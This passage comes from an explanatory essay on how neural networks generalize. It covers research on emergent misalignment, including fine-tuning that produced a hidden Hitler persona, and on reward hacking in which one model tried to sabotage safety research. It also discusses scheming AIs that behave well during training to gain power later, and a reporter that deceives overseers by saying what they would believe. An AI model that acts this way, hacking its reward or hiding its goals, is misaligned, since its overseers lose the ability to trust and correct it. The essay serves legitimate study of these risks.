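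Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, produced the effect in much smaller models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-27B, which came out in 2026. They chose questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein had the model complete neutral sentences, so the two studies could easily disagree about the same model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) addresses this problem by applying a single procedure to eight open models and 13 datasets. The closed models in these studies (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini) date from 2024 and 2025.

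### Why the broad lesson might be easier

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues asked why a model would learn the broad lesson when a narrow one fits the data equally well. They published their answer in 2025 and, in a fuller version, in 2026 as *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They worked with bad medical advice, and first had to show that a model could learn the narrow lesson at all. To force it, they added a penalty to the training objective:

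$$\text{objective} = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda \cdot D_{\text{elsewhere}}.$$

The first term is the usual loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the bad medical advice. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is a penalty for how far the model's predictions on other topics have moved from the original model's. Training with this penalty produced a model that gave bad medical advice and otherwise behaved normally. The network can therefore learn the narrow lesson, but ordinary training doesn't lead to it.

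They then compared the efficiency and stability of the narrow and broad solutions. The broad solution was more efficient, meaning that it reached a lower loss on the medical data for a given norm (the overall size of the change to the weights). It was also more stable, keeping its low loss better when they disturbed each solution with random noise. By these measures the broad lesson is simpler for the network, even though it changes the model's behavior on far more questions.

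An invented example shows how a broader change in behavior can need a smaller change in weights. Suppose a model represents each request for advice by three numbers. The first is always 2, the second is 1 if the topic is medical and 0 otherwise, and the third is 1 if the topic is financial and 0 otherwise. A medical request is then (2, 1, 0) and a financial one (2, 0, 1). The model's tendency to give bad advice is the sum of the three numbers, each multiplied by its own weight. The weights start at zero, and the goal of fine-tuning is to set them so that the tendency is 1 on medical requests.

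| Lesson | Smallest weights that work | Norm | Medical tendency | Financial tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition on finance | 0.40, 0.20, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Finance must stay at 0 | 0.22, 0.56, −0.44 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

The model represents a medical request mainly as a request for advice, so the smallest change that fits the medical examples acts mostly on that shared feature, and financial advice goes bad too. Keeping financial advice good takes a change two-thirds larger, because one weight has to cancel another. Gradient descent on medical examples alone ends at the smaller change, in the first row. If the shared number were 0.5 instead of 2, the financial tendency would be 0.2, and the narrow lesson would need a change 2 percent larger than the broad one.

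Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without using a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time. No schedule they tried led to a model that fit the data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. In most runs, misalignment grew steadily as the training loss fell.

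The order in which models learn the two lessons is harder to explain. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models at intervals during training and found that the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task before any significant misalignment appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level by step 8 of 40 and became misaligned only afterward. If the broad lesson is easier, it should appear at least as early as the narrow one. Schreiber and Goldstein describe emergent misalignment as a product of overtraining that developers can usually avoid by stopping earlier.

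The two findings may be compatible. A model can write insecure code reliably long before its training loss stops falling, and Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment follows the loss. A broad change could also be present early on but too small for a statistical test to detect. Still, the early checkpoints show that a model can have most of the narrow skill with little of the broad misbehavior, even without an added penalty.

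### Ninety facts about one man

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) looked for broad changes in models fine-tuned on data with nothing harmful in it. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned to use outdated bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, stating for instance that the United States has 38 states.

Their best-known example used 90 questions about personal matters, with answers that matched the life of Adolf Hitler. The answer for favorite composer, for instance, was Wagner. No answer mentioned Hitler or politics, and each was true of many people. Every question included an instruction to answer in the same unusual format. The researchers mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the whole set.

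When a question asked for the unusual format, the model now took on Hitler's identity. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training and found that, with the format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time and gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11 percent of the time. Without the format, it called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Evans said that when asked about politics, which the researchers had carefully left out of the training data, the model expressed Hitler's views, including plans to expand Germany's territory. The method also worked with US presidents, even early ones who appear much less often in the text that models learn from.

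A rough calculation shows why such a small set is enough. If each answer independently fit one person in ten, a dozen answers would together fit only one person in a trillion. "Answer as Hitler would" is also a much shorter description of the data than a list of the answers. If every question has ten plausible answers, memorizing the answers to 90 questions takes about 300 bits, while picking one person out of a million takes about 20. The rule is this short only because the model learned Hitler's biography in pretraining and can derive the 90 answers from it.

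This is a clear case of a simplicity bias that works like human reasoning. A well-read person shown all 90 answers might well make the same guess. A developer could still miss the problem, because someone checking the examples one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

### A character who would write such code

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain the insecure code result in the same way. In their account, pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each new training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the assistant more malicious in general.

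Qureshi objected to Evans that becoming broadly evil seems a larger departure from a helpful assistant than becoming slightly evil, so it is strange to call the broad change simpler. Evans said there is no full explanation yet, and that networks can learn very specific habits. But he thought what mattered was how simple the assistant's character is. An assistant that is kind and honest about everything except Python, where it is treacherous, would have a very odd personality, and hardly anyone like that appears in the pretraining text.

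Like grue, the odd assistant needs an extra clause in its description ("helpful, unless the request is for code"), because ordinary writing has no ready-made category for such a person. The comparison by Soligo and colleagues also partly answers Qureshi's objection, since broad misalignment can be a smaller change in the weights even though it is a larger change in behavior.

Some evidence for this account comes from inside the models. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, to find which features became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One of them, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The written reasoning of the reasoning models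 sometimes included a named character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for text that activated them. Much of that text was stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakens features that normally protect against misbehavior, so a model may become misaligned partly because it loses its old character.

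These experiments show that the features causally influence misalignment. However, "persona" is the researchers' interpretation of the texts that activate a feature, and a feature for hostile language in general might produce similar results.

### Spreading by resemblance

Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. Using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, compared with close to zero in the original models.

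The example with three weights predicts this result. The more similarly the network represents two kinds of request, the more a change learned on one carries over to the other, and this explanation doesn't require a character. The correlation of −0.73 overstates how predictable single answers are, because Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer where the correlation was strongest. However, they found the same trend in many other layers.

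The form of the data mattered as well as its content. When researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. A person who reads that a patient should ignore a doctor learns the same thing about the author whether the advice is a sentence or a Python function, so the drop differs from how people would probably generalize.

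Li and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with ordinary models told to act evil. The instructed models gave harmful answers more often, but on average the harmfulness of their answers had almost no relation to how far a question was from the training data. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. Their comparison is good evidence against a complete change, which would make the model equally evil everywhere, but weaker evidence against a partial one. An instruction to be evil applies to the whole conversation, while a learned character might emerge more strongly the more a question resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas" of this kind.

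Soligo and colleagues had earlier reported that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets shared much the same internal direction for misalignment, as one would expect if there were a single "evil" setting. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the directions had a similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). But the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3 percent. The broad lesson apparently differs between some datasets, so the finding that it is more efficient than the narrow one may depend on the dataset.

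Training a chatbot on harmless tastes can have the same effect as training it on harmful advice. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular preferences in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned. Fine-tuning on popular preferences did not have this effect. Most people would not take a taste for bad recorder music as a sign of malice, so if the model is inferring a character from these preferences, it is inferring a different one than a human reader would.

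None of these studies showed people the insecure code and asked how its author would answer unrelated questions, which would have tested what people infer from it. The survey of researchers is not a substitute, because respondents predicted how a network would behave, and someone could think poorly of a person who writes such code without expecting a network to become like that person.

### Changing the request instead of the answers

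The control with a legitimate request suggested inoculation prompting, a way to prevent emergent misalignment. Researchers leave the bad answers in the training data but add an instruction asking for the bad behavior, then remove the instruction when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues first tested this on harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer math problems in Spanish and in capital letters, and it then did both on other topics too. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with ordinary letters. The instruction changed which habit the model carried over, even though the training answers were the same.

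When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was added to every insecure-code training example, the model still learned to write insecure code, but most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it fell from roughly 20 percent to 3 percent in GPT-4.1-mini. A detailed description of code with subtle errors also worked. A similar-looking instruction that mentioned code but not the errors did not, so the meaning of the added words mattered.

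Marks and colleagues read this as support for their account. If the prompt asks for insecure code, writing it shows only that the assistant follows instructions, so there is no reason to expect training on it to make the assistant malicious. A person would reason the same way about a coworker who wrote vulnerable code for a security class.

Tan and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on motives. Training changes the weights more when an answer is more surprising to the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a piece of insecure code a probability of 1 percent under an ordinary prompt and 50 percent after the added instruction. The surprise falls from 6.6 bits to 1 bit, so there is much less surprise for training to reduce by changing the model's general behavior. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers and others, 2025), a second paper on the method, proposes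 choosing the instruction that best brings out the unwanted behavior before training, and so makes it less surprising.

One experiment favors the explanation based on surprise. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model to speak Spanish whenever its instructions said "You are Bob". When they then fine-tuned the model on capitalized Spanish answers with that sentence added, the sentence reduced the spread of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction. Although the sentence gives no reason to speak Spanish, it works because the model has learned to speak Spanish after it. The matching experiment with "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect, though, so surprise may not be the whole explanation either.

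### When an opposite instruction has the same effect

Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculated model's bad behavior returns much more widely than it would if the model had understood the instruction as a person would. In that case, it should return only when someone gives that instruction or one with a similar meaning. They repeated the training on the 90 facts about Hitler, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no instruction at test time, most of the models almost never gave their name as Hitler. With the training instruction, they did so nearly every time, compared with 31 percent for models that had not been inoculated.

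"Never adopt any unexpected characters" also made the models adopt the Hitler persona again at substantial rates, although it means the opposite of the original instruction. So did some instructions that shared only a few words with the original. The results varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculating instruction caused far fewer problems. Still, a person told never to adopt unexpected characters would not respond by adopting one. The easiest condition for these models to learn apparently depended more on how the instructions looked than on what they meant.

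The legitimate-request control had a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. The figure was only 0.3 percent for GPT-4o, the model on which Betley and colleagues reported the original finding, so the finding holds up better for that model.

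Adding ordinary examples to the training data had a comparable result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe. The safe recipes rule out "always harm the user", and the model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when a question mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned. The intended lesson, if there is one, concerns fish recipes, but the model had learned something closer to "be harmful when the sea comes up", which fits every recipe just as well. With the broadest rule excluded, the model learned the next one that was easy for it, which was still far broader than the data required.

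Inoculation may work better in the kind of training companies use. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, such as by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Models that learned to do this became broadly misaligned, and one tried to sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that such hacks were acceptable reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. These models were learning from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues found in their own tests that each of these conditions weakened hidden triggers, though neither removed them completely.

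*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether the innocent explanation could be given to a model as a belief instead of an instruction, by training it on synthetic documents which said that reward hacking is compatible with being a well-behaved assistant. The model stated this belief when asked, defended it in debates and judged its own hacks more favorably. But when it learned to hack, the belief did not protect it from becoming misaligned, whereas an instruction in the training prompts did. A person who sincerely thinks a practice is acceptable can engage in it without concluding that they are a bad person, but this model's stated belief had little influence on what it learned from its own behavior.

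## The dispute over what this means for the goals of advanced AI

Testers can detect that a chatbot has become broadly misaligned by asking it a few questions. Some AI safety researchers worry more about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training only because doing so will help it gain power later and pursue other goals. A schemer and an AI with the intended goal would behave alike in training, so the network's inductive bias would determine which one the developers got.

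### The case for optimism

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argued that deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way people want, because otherwise it would not be economically useful. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

Their main target was a counting argument from *Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. According to the argument, many different long-term goals would give an AI a reason to behave well in training, because good behavior keeps it running until it can pursue them. An AI that behaves well for this reason is called a schemer. Far fewer goals lead to good behavior for its own sake, so there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, and other things equal, training is more likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a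 looser version, in which scheming only deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope answered with a parallel argument about arithmetic. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer on all 992 examples. Almost none of those functions add correctly in general. A counting argument therefore implies that the network will fail on new problems, but networks trained this way do generalize to them.

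Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. When researchers rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples, the resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds.

The arithmetic example and the experiments with random weights both refute any argument that treats all functions as equally likely. Hubinger replied that his own counting arguments were always about programs, not functions, and more programs compute a simple rule than a complex one. Suppose the shortest program for one rule is 20 bits long and the shortest for another is 60. Adding text that does nothing lengthens a program without changing what it computes, so among programs of 100 bits, roughly 2^80 compute the first rule and 2^40 compute the second. Counting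 programs therefore predicts that a network will learn to add. It predicts scheming only if schemers are simple, so the number of possible schemers matters little.

Belrose and Pope also had positive reasons for optimism. In the discussion below the essay, their claim was defended on the grounds that people design network architectures to work well, that brains and networks work on similar principles, and that people and networks learn from similar data about the same world. The essay adds that networks favor low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little as their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to make a "treacherous turn", changing its behavior dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with misbehaving.

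Another of their reasons is now less convincing. They describe modern networks as collections of shallower networks, which would have trouble with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to require. But models that write out their reasoning before they answer can spread it over many passes through the same layers, so the number of layers doesn't limit the length of the chain.

### What economic usefulness is evidence of

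One commenter called the claim about economic usefulness misleading, arguing that people have become fairly good at predicting how networks generalize and use this skill to get what they want. When a network generalizes badly, its developers look for a gap in the data, collect examples to fill it and train again. The commenter compared this to artillery, where shells tend to land on the chosen targets because gunners have learned to aim, not because the laws of motion are biased toward those targets.

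Someone else defended the original wording with a different comparison. The routes a person takes home from work are strongly biased toward being short, since otherwise the person would take other ones. The commenter accepted this, but pointed out that it doesn't address the concern of someone who has specific reasons to think a new route will be long.

Much of the success of image networks involved deliberately steering them toward the intended generalization. Researchers repainted photographs to make networks use shape, and labeled the backgrounds of bird pictures to help networks recognize the birds. An economically useful product is therefore evidence about the combined effect of the network's bias and the developers' adjustments.

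Still, aiming alone can't produce the intended rule. Even with ten yes-or-no features, an astronomical number of rules can fit the training data, and each further example only halves that number. A developer who adds a few examples will get the intended rule only if the network already ranks it well above nearly all the others. So the usefulness of deep learning is good evidence that intended rules are often near the top of a network's ranking. It is weaker evidence that they come first without help, and weaker still for situations the developers never thought to test.

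Another participant objected that saying people design architectures to be good assumes the problem is already solved. Designers judge an architecture by its scores on particular tests, and a schemer could score well on all of them. The reply was that it isn't clear schemers would score well, and that schemers could be unlikely even if they did. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects scheming by default, but it doesn't show that high scores are evidence against scheming.

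### An agent that ran past the coin

The standard experiment on learned goals uses CoinRun, the video game that Hubinger mentioned in his talk. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles. It receives 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated a wide variety of levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

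The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still got through the levels competently, but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but its apparent goal turns out to be wrong. The result was consistent across several training runs.

"Go right" and "go to the wall" would both explain this behavior, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

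The agent also had a second component, a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and they were not discernibly different when a coin was visible. The two components had learned different substitutes for the coin, although they trained on the same levels.

Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Randomizing its position in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced how often the agent later skipped the coin, and randomizing it in more levels reduced this further.

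*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication with a different training algorithm and ten training runs. Agents trained on levels where the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth learned to find coins anywhere in a level. As a control, the researchers also made the coin invisible. The original agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had apparently been collecting coins only by accident.

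Those accidents can make an agent look better than it is. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a *CoinRun* agent with standard training got the coin in 59.1 percent of levels where the coin's position was random, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5 percent. They think the trained agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

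### What each side takes from CoinRun

People who worry about AI goals point out that CoinRun correctly rewarded the agent only for getting coins, and the agent still learned to do something else. Langosco and colleagues say that an ambiguity like this makes failure unavoidable if the algorithm's inductive biases don't match the intended behavior.

Optimists point out that the agent learned to seek the coin when the coin's position was randomized in only 2 percent of training levels. One contributor to the debate noted that astronomically many other rules also fit this mix of levels, including strange ones such as seeking the coin only in levels that resemble the randomized ones. Once the data excluded "go right", the intended goal was apparently the next simplest rule. The contributor's claim that the randomization "fixed the problem" is too strong, since agents trained with more randomization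 did better still.

Both readings are correct but incomplete. On both, the network ranks "go right" above "get the coin" and ranks both above countless other rules. The readings differ on whether developers will usually notice the top-ranked rule and know how to exclude it.

The remedy sometimes takes more variety in training. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find cheese in a maze while the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and later it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This variety may have given the agent little reason to change, because the corner is still a good guess when the cheese is never far from it. But in the CoinRun replication, varying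 the coin's position only within one end of the level was enough. It would have been hard to predict which game needed more variety.

A third experiment resembles the example of the blue circles and red squares. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze was then put in a maze with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, choosing color over shape. This supports Hubinger's guess about the colored shapes better than anything in his talk, although "always" would still overstate it. It isn't clear that the agent made a mistake, because nothing in its training indicated whether the goal was to reach lines or yellow things.

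Armstrong and colleagues tried to settle that sort of question by asking a person. Their agent explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in new positions. Their algorithm then produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person looked at one image for each goal and picked the coin goal. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7 percent of levels. An agent that pursued both goals without asking anyone got it in 65.4 percent.

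The result comes from a company testing its own proprietary algorithm on a problem with a known answer, so it needs independent confirmation. It still fits the idea that the intended goal ranked near the top, since the algorithm needed only two guesses to include it. The person's job was also easy because one picture could show the difference between the goals, whereas a picture of an AI behaving well in training would not show whether it was scheming.

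### What a schemer would have to lack

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope infer from the general success of deep learning that training will also avoid schemers. Carlsmith questioned in a comment whether that success has much to do with avoiding schemers.

Carlsmith imagines that a man named Bob went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing else, Carlsmith would think it fairly likely that Bob chose a Chinese restaurant. In the example, he then learns that Bob played golf the week before, when he could have chosen from a thousand movie theaters, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Counting the options would have wrongly favored a movie, but that is little evidence about where Bob ate. It would be stronger evidence if a single preference explained both choices.

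Carlsmith therefore asks for a property that explains why networks generalize well and that schemers lack. One candidate is behaving similarly in training and afterward, but a schemer might do that too, since it pursues the same goal throughout and only its opportunities change. Another candidate is simplicity, which would require showing that schemers aren't simple.

He also wants to know what X predicts about failures that involve no scheming, such as the one in CoinRun. If X is "generalizes the way people want", the agent should have gone for the coin. If X is instead a preference for rules that are simple for the network, it can explain both the agent that ran past the coin and the one that learned to seek it, but it doesn't obviously exclude schemers.

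Belrose and Pope's most specific argument is that networks prefer low-frequency functions. Their case is reasonable if sensitivity is the right measure of simplicity, because a treacherous turn is a large change in output caused by a small change in input. Measuring simplicity by description length could give the opposite answer, because "Do whatever best serves this goal" is a short rule that can produce obedience in one situation and rebellion in a slightly different one. Parity also has a short description and high sensitivity, and it is hard for networks to learn, which counts in favor of Belrose and Pope.

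Other evidence counts against them. On average, small changes to the input have little effect on a network's output, but adversarial examples show that a change too small to see can still alter it completely. In fine-tuned chatbots, replacing a road trip with a fishing trip in a question was enough to bring out harmful answers. The comparison with a scheming AI is imperfect, because the chatbots' training data contained the harmful behavior, whereas a schemer's would contain only good behavior until it began to misbehave.

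A cue that looks subtle to people may also not be subtle inside a network. A capable model might represent "nobody can stop me now" as prominently as it represents the topic of a conversation. Changing a few words could then greatly change its internal activity, so a large change in its behavior would not be a response to a small difference. Whether networks form such a representation has to be tested by experiment, since it can't be inferred from the frequency argument.

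Belrose and Pope also parodied the simplicity argument. By its logic, a preference for simplicity should lead to overfitting, because a network that overfits could do something very simple outside its training data, such as always giving the same answer. Carlsmith doubts that the parody works, because it counts only the part of the rule that applies to new inputs. A rule that does the task properly on the training data and then switches to a constant answer needs an extra clause specifying when to switch, much as the definition of grue does.

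He conceded that if there is active evidence that the biases of training disfavor schemers, it could quickly outweigh anything a counting argument suggests. He said he would rather see people examine that evidence than debate how to count.

### A bias that every learner needs

Hubinger would take little comfort from similarity between people and networks, even if someone established it. In the exchange about texture and shape, he argued that both must have a simplicity bias, since both generalize. But if that is all they share, the shared bias explains why both can learn, not why people value what they value, and it gives no reason to expect a network to value the same things. He thinks this would be true even if people and networks had 99 percent of their inductive biases in common.

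A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay made a similar point: a bear's brain, or a psychopath's, is far more like an ordinary human brain than any artificial network is, but nobody would expect either to generalize moral lessons well. The reply from the essay's side was that it all depends on what "similar" means, and that the relevant similarity is in how brains and networks learn, by starting from random connections and making many small local adjustments. A bear's brain learns that way too, so this similarity can't be enough to produce human values.

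Hubinger's argument has a weakness in how it describes the shared simplicity bias. Two learners can both prefer short rules and still disagree about which rule is shorter. A figure of 99 percent therefore means little without a list of the cases in the other 1 percent, which could be exactly the cases where the intended rule and a shortcut are nearly tied.

The argument is also strongest for a network trained from scratch. Pretraining on human writing changes which rules are simple for a network, as the grammar experiments showed, and gives it concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before anyone trains it to be honest or helpful. A language model therefore shares something much more specific with people than a general preference for simplicity. Emergent misalignment is a reason not to rely too heavily on this, because models also learn the concept of a villain from human writing.

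Only a modest version of Hubinger's conclusion holds up, which is that a shared simplicity bias doesn't guarantee shared goals. Anyone who expects shared goals needs a further reason to expect them. The argument gives no reason to think that the bias favors bad goals over good ones.

### An honest report and a believable one

In the 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, described a case in which the unwanted rule might be the simpler one. An AI protects a diamond in a vault by predicting what will happen if it operates the locks and alarms in various ways. People watch the vault through cameras. To predict well, the AI needs a detailed internal model of the vault, and this model may contain facts that the cameras don't show.

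To find out what the AI knows, the developers add a component called a reporter, which reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer. At least two rules fit those cases. The reporter could report what the AI's own model implies, which Christiano and his coauthors call direct translation, or it could predict what a person looking at the camera images would believe and report that.

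| What happens | Report of what the AI knows | Report of what a person would believe |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Still there | Still there |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera | Gone | Still there |

The training data contain cases like those in the top two rows. Developers can't label cases like the last one correctly, because they would be fooled too. They could stage a few such thefts and add them to the data. But a reporter that predicts what a well-informed person would believe would also get the staged cases right, and it would still be wrong about any trick nobody had thought of.

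Reporting what the AI knows may be harder than reporting what a person would conclude from the camera images, even though the AI already has the information. Its internal model might not contain anything that plainly corresponds to a diamond. A very capable system might represent the vault in terms of atoms, or of concepts that people don't have, and the reporter would then have to translate those into human concepts. That translation may get longer as the AI becomes more sophisticated, while a description of how people draw conclusions from camera images stays about the same length. An AI that has learned to predict people may already contain such a description.

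If the AI thinks about the vault much as people do, honest reporting is probably simpler, because an honest reporter only has to look up one existing concept, while a dishonest one has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the images. Which rule is simpler therefore depends on how similar the AI's concepts are to human ones. Christiano and his coauthors wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they asked whether dishonest reporting could be simpler and did not measure whether it usually is.

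Mistakes in the labels add to the problem by favoring a reporter that outputs what people would believe over an honest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give the wrong answer in one training case in a hundred. The first reporter fits the labels perfectly, while the honest reporter's answers differ from the labels in those cases. Encoding the differences takes about 0.08 bits per label, or about 8,000 bits over 100,000 labels. More data of the same kind therefore counts against the honest reporter, which is the intended rule. More data would eventually favor the intended rule if the shortcut made more mistakes in training than the intended rule did.

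### How much simpler a schemer's goal could be

An AI can tell people what they would believe anyway without having any goals, but the argument that simplicity favors schemers concerns AIs that have them. In his talk, Hubinger illustrated the argument with three figures who would all obey the Bible. Jesus Christ wants the same things as God. Martin Luther wants to do what the Bible says, whatever that is. Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God is a good bet, obeys because he expects to benefit. Only one set of desires makes someone like Christ, and several could make someone like Luther, but almost any could lead someone to Pascal's conclusion. A schemer is like Pascal. Nearly any long-term goal can lead to scheming, so training can produce a schemer with a very simple one.

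Carlsmith examines this argument in *Scheming AIs* and tries to estimate how much complexity a schemer would save. He first separates several meanings of "simple". One is the length of a program that describes what the network does. Another is the number of parameters the network uses to do it, which he prefers because training has to allocate parameters. He sets aside a third, in which "simple" means "likely", because it makes the claim that training favors simplicity true by definition.

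He then makes a rough estimate, assuming that a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1 percent of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts about as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, so a schemer whose goal took only one parameter would save at most a millionth of the model's capacity.

Even that is far too generous, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty: it has to understand what its developers want in order to pretend to want it. Both kinds of AI therefore use parameters to represent the concept, and they differ only in how many more they need to make a concept into a goal. Carlsmith compares making a concept into a goal to looking something up in a database. If a model had 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, 50 bits would be enough to give each a separate address. At one parameter per bit, a schemer whose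 goal had the shortest possible address would save about 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of the total. He doesn't put much trust in this comparison, but he uses it to argue that the saving is probably tiny.

How much a saving of 50 parameters matters depends on why training favors simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler goal leaves more parameters for other work, which raises the reward. If so, 50 parameters in a trillion should hardly matter. But the bias might work more like the one in networks with random weights, where complexity limits how probable a function can be. If every added bit halves a function's probability, a function that is 50 bits simpler is 2^50, or about 10^15, times as probable, and the saving would matter even though it is a tiny share of the model's capacity.

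By the same arithmetic, a schemer that needed 50 extra bits elsewhere would lose the whole advantage, and there is good reason to think it would need some extra bits. An honest AI can simply do the task, whereas a schemer has to notice that it is in training, work out that a high reward serves its goal, and keep checking whether it is time to stop cooperating. Carlsmith suggests this reasoning could take extra parameters as well as extra time. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, he said the extra reasoning seems more important to him than the simpler goal.

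A defender of the argument could answer that a capable AI already knows how to plan and to predict what people will do, so scheming may require little new planning ability, just as a new goal requires few new concepts. Reusing these abilities would save parameters, but it wouldn't save time, since the schemer still has to think about more than the task. Overall, a schemer could be more or less complex than an honest AI, and nobody can measure the difference for a real model. More training data wouldn't settle the matter either, because a successful schemer fits the data as well as an honest AI does.

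The argument also leads to the strange prediction that if training selects only for the simplest possible long-term goal, a schemer's goal should have no particular connection to the training task. In Carlsmith's example, an AI trained to collect gold coins ends up wanting to maximize hydrogen, supposing that is the simplest goal. He doubts that schemers' goals would be so unrelated to training, and the game experiments give him some support. The agents learned to go right, to go to a corner or to gather keys, all of which had helped them earn rewards. If familiarity in training makes a goal simpler, the intended goal becomes simpler too, because it is usually one of the most familiar things in training.

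He thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals than other AIs, other things equal, but that the difference may be quite small. He does not consider the simplicity argument a major reason to expect scheming.

### Regular is not the same as intended

The dispute resumed in 2025 on the forum LessWrong, after the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superhuman AI. An article about the same dangers had compared training data to one shape and the AI to another, and said that many differently shaped AIs would pass the same test. A critic said this analogy repeats the counting argument's mistake of ignoring inductive biases.

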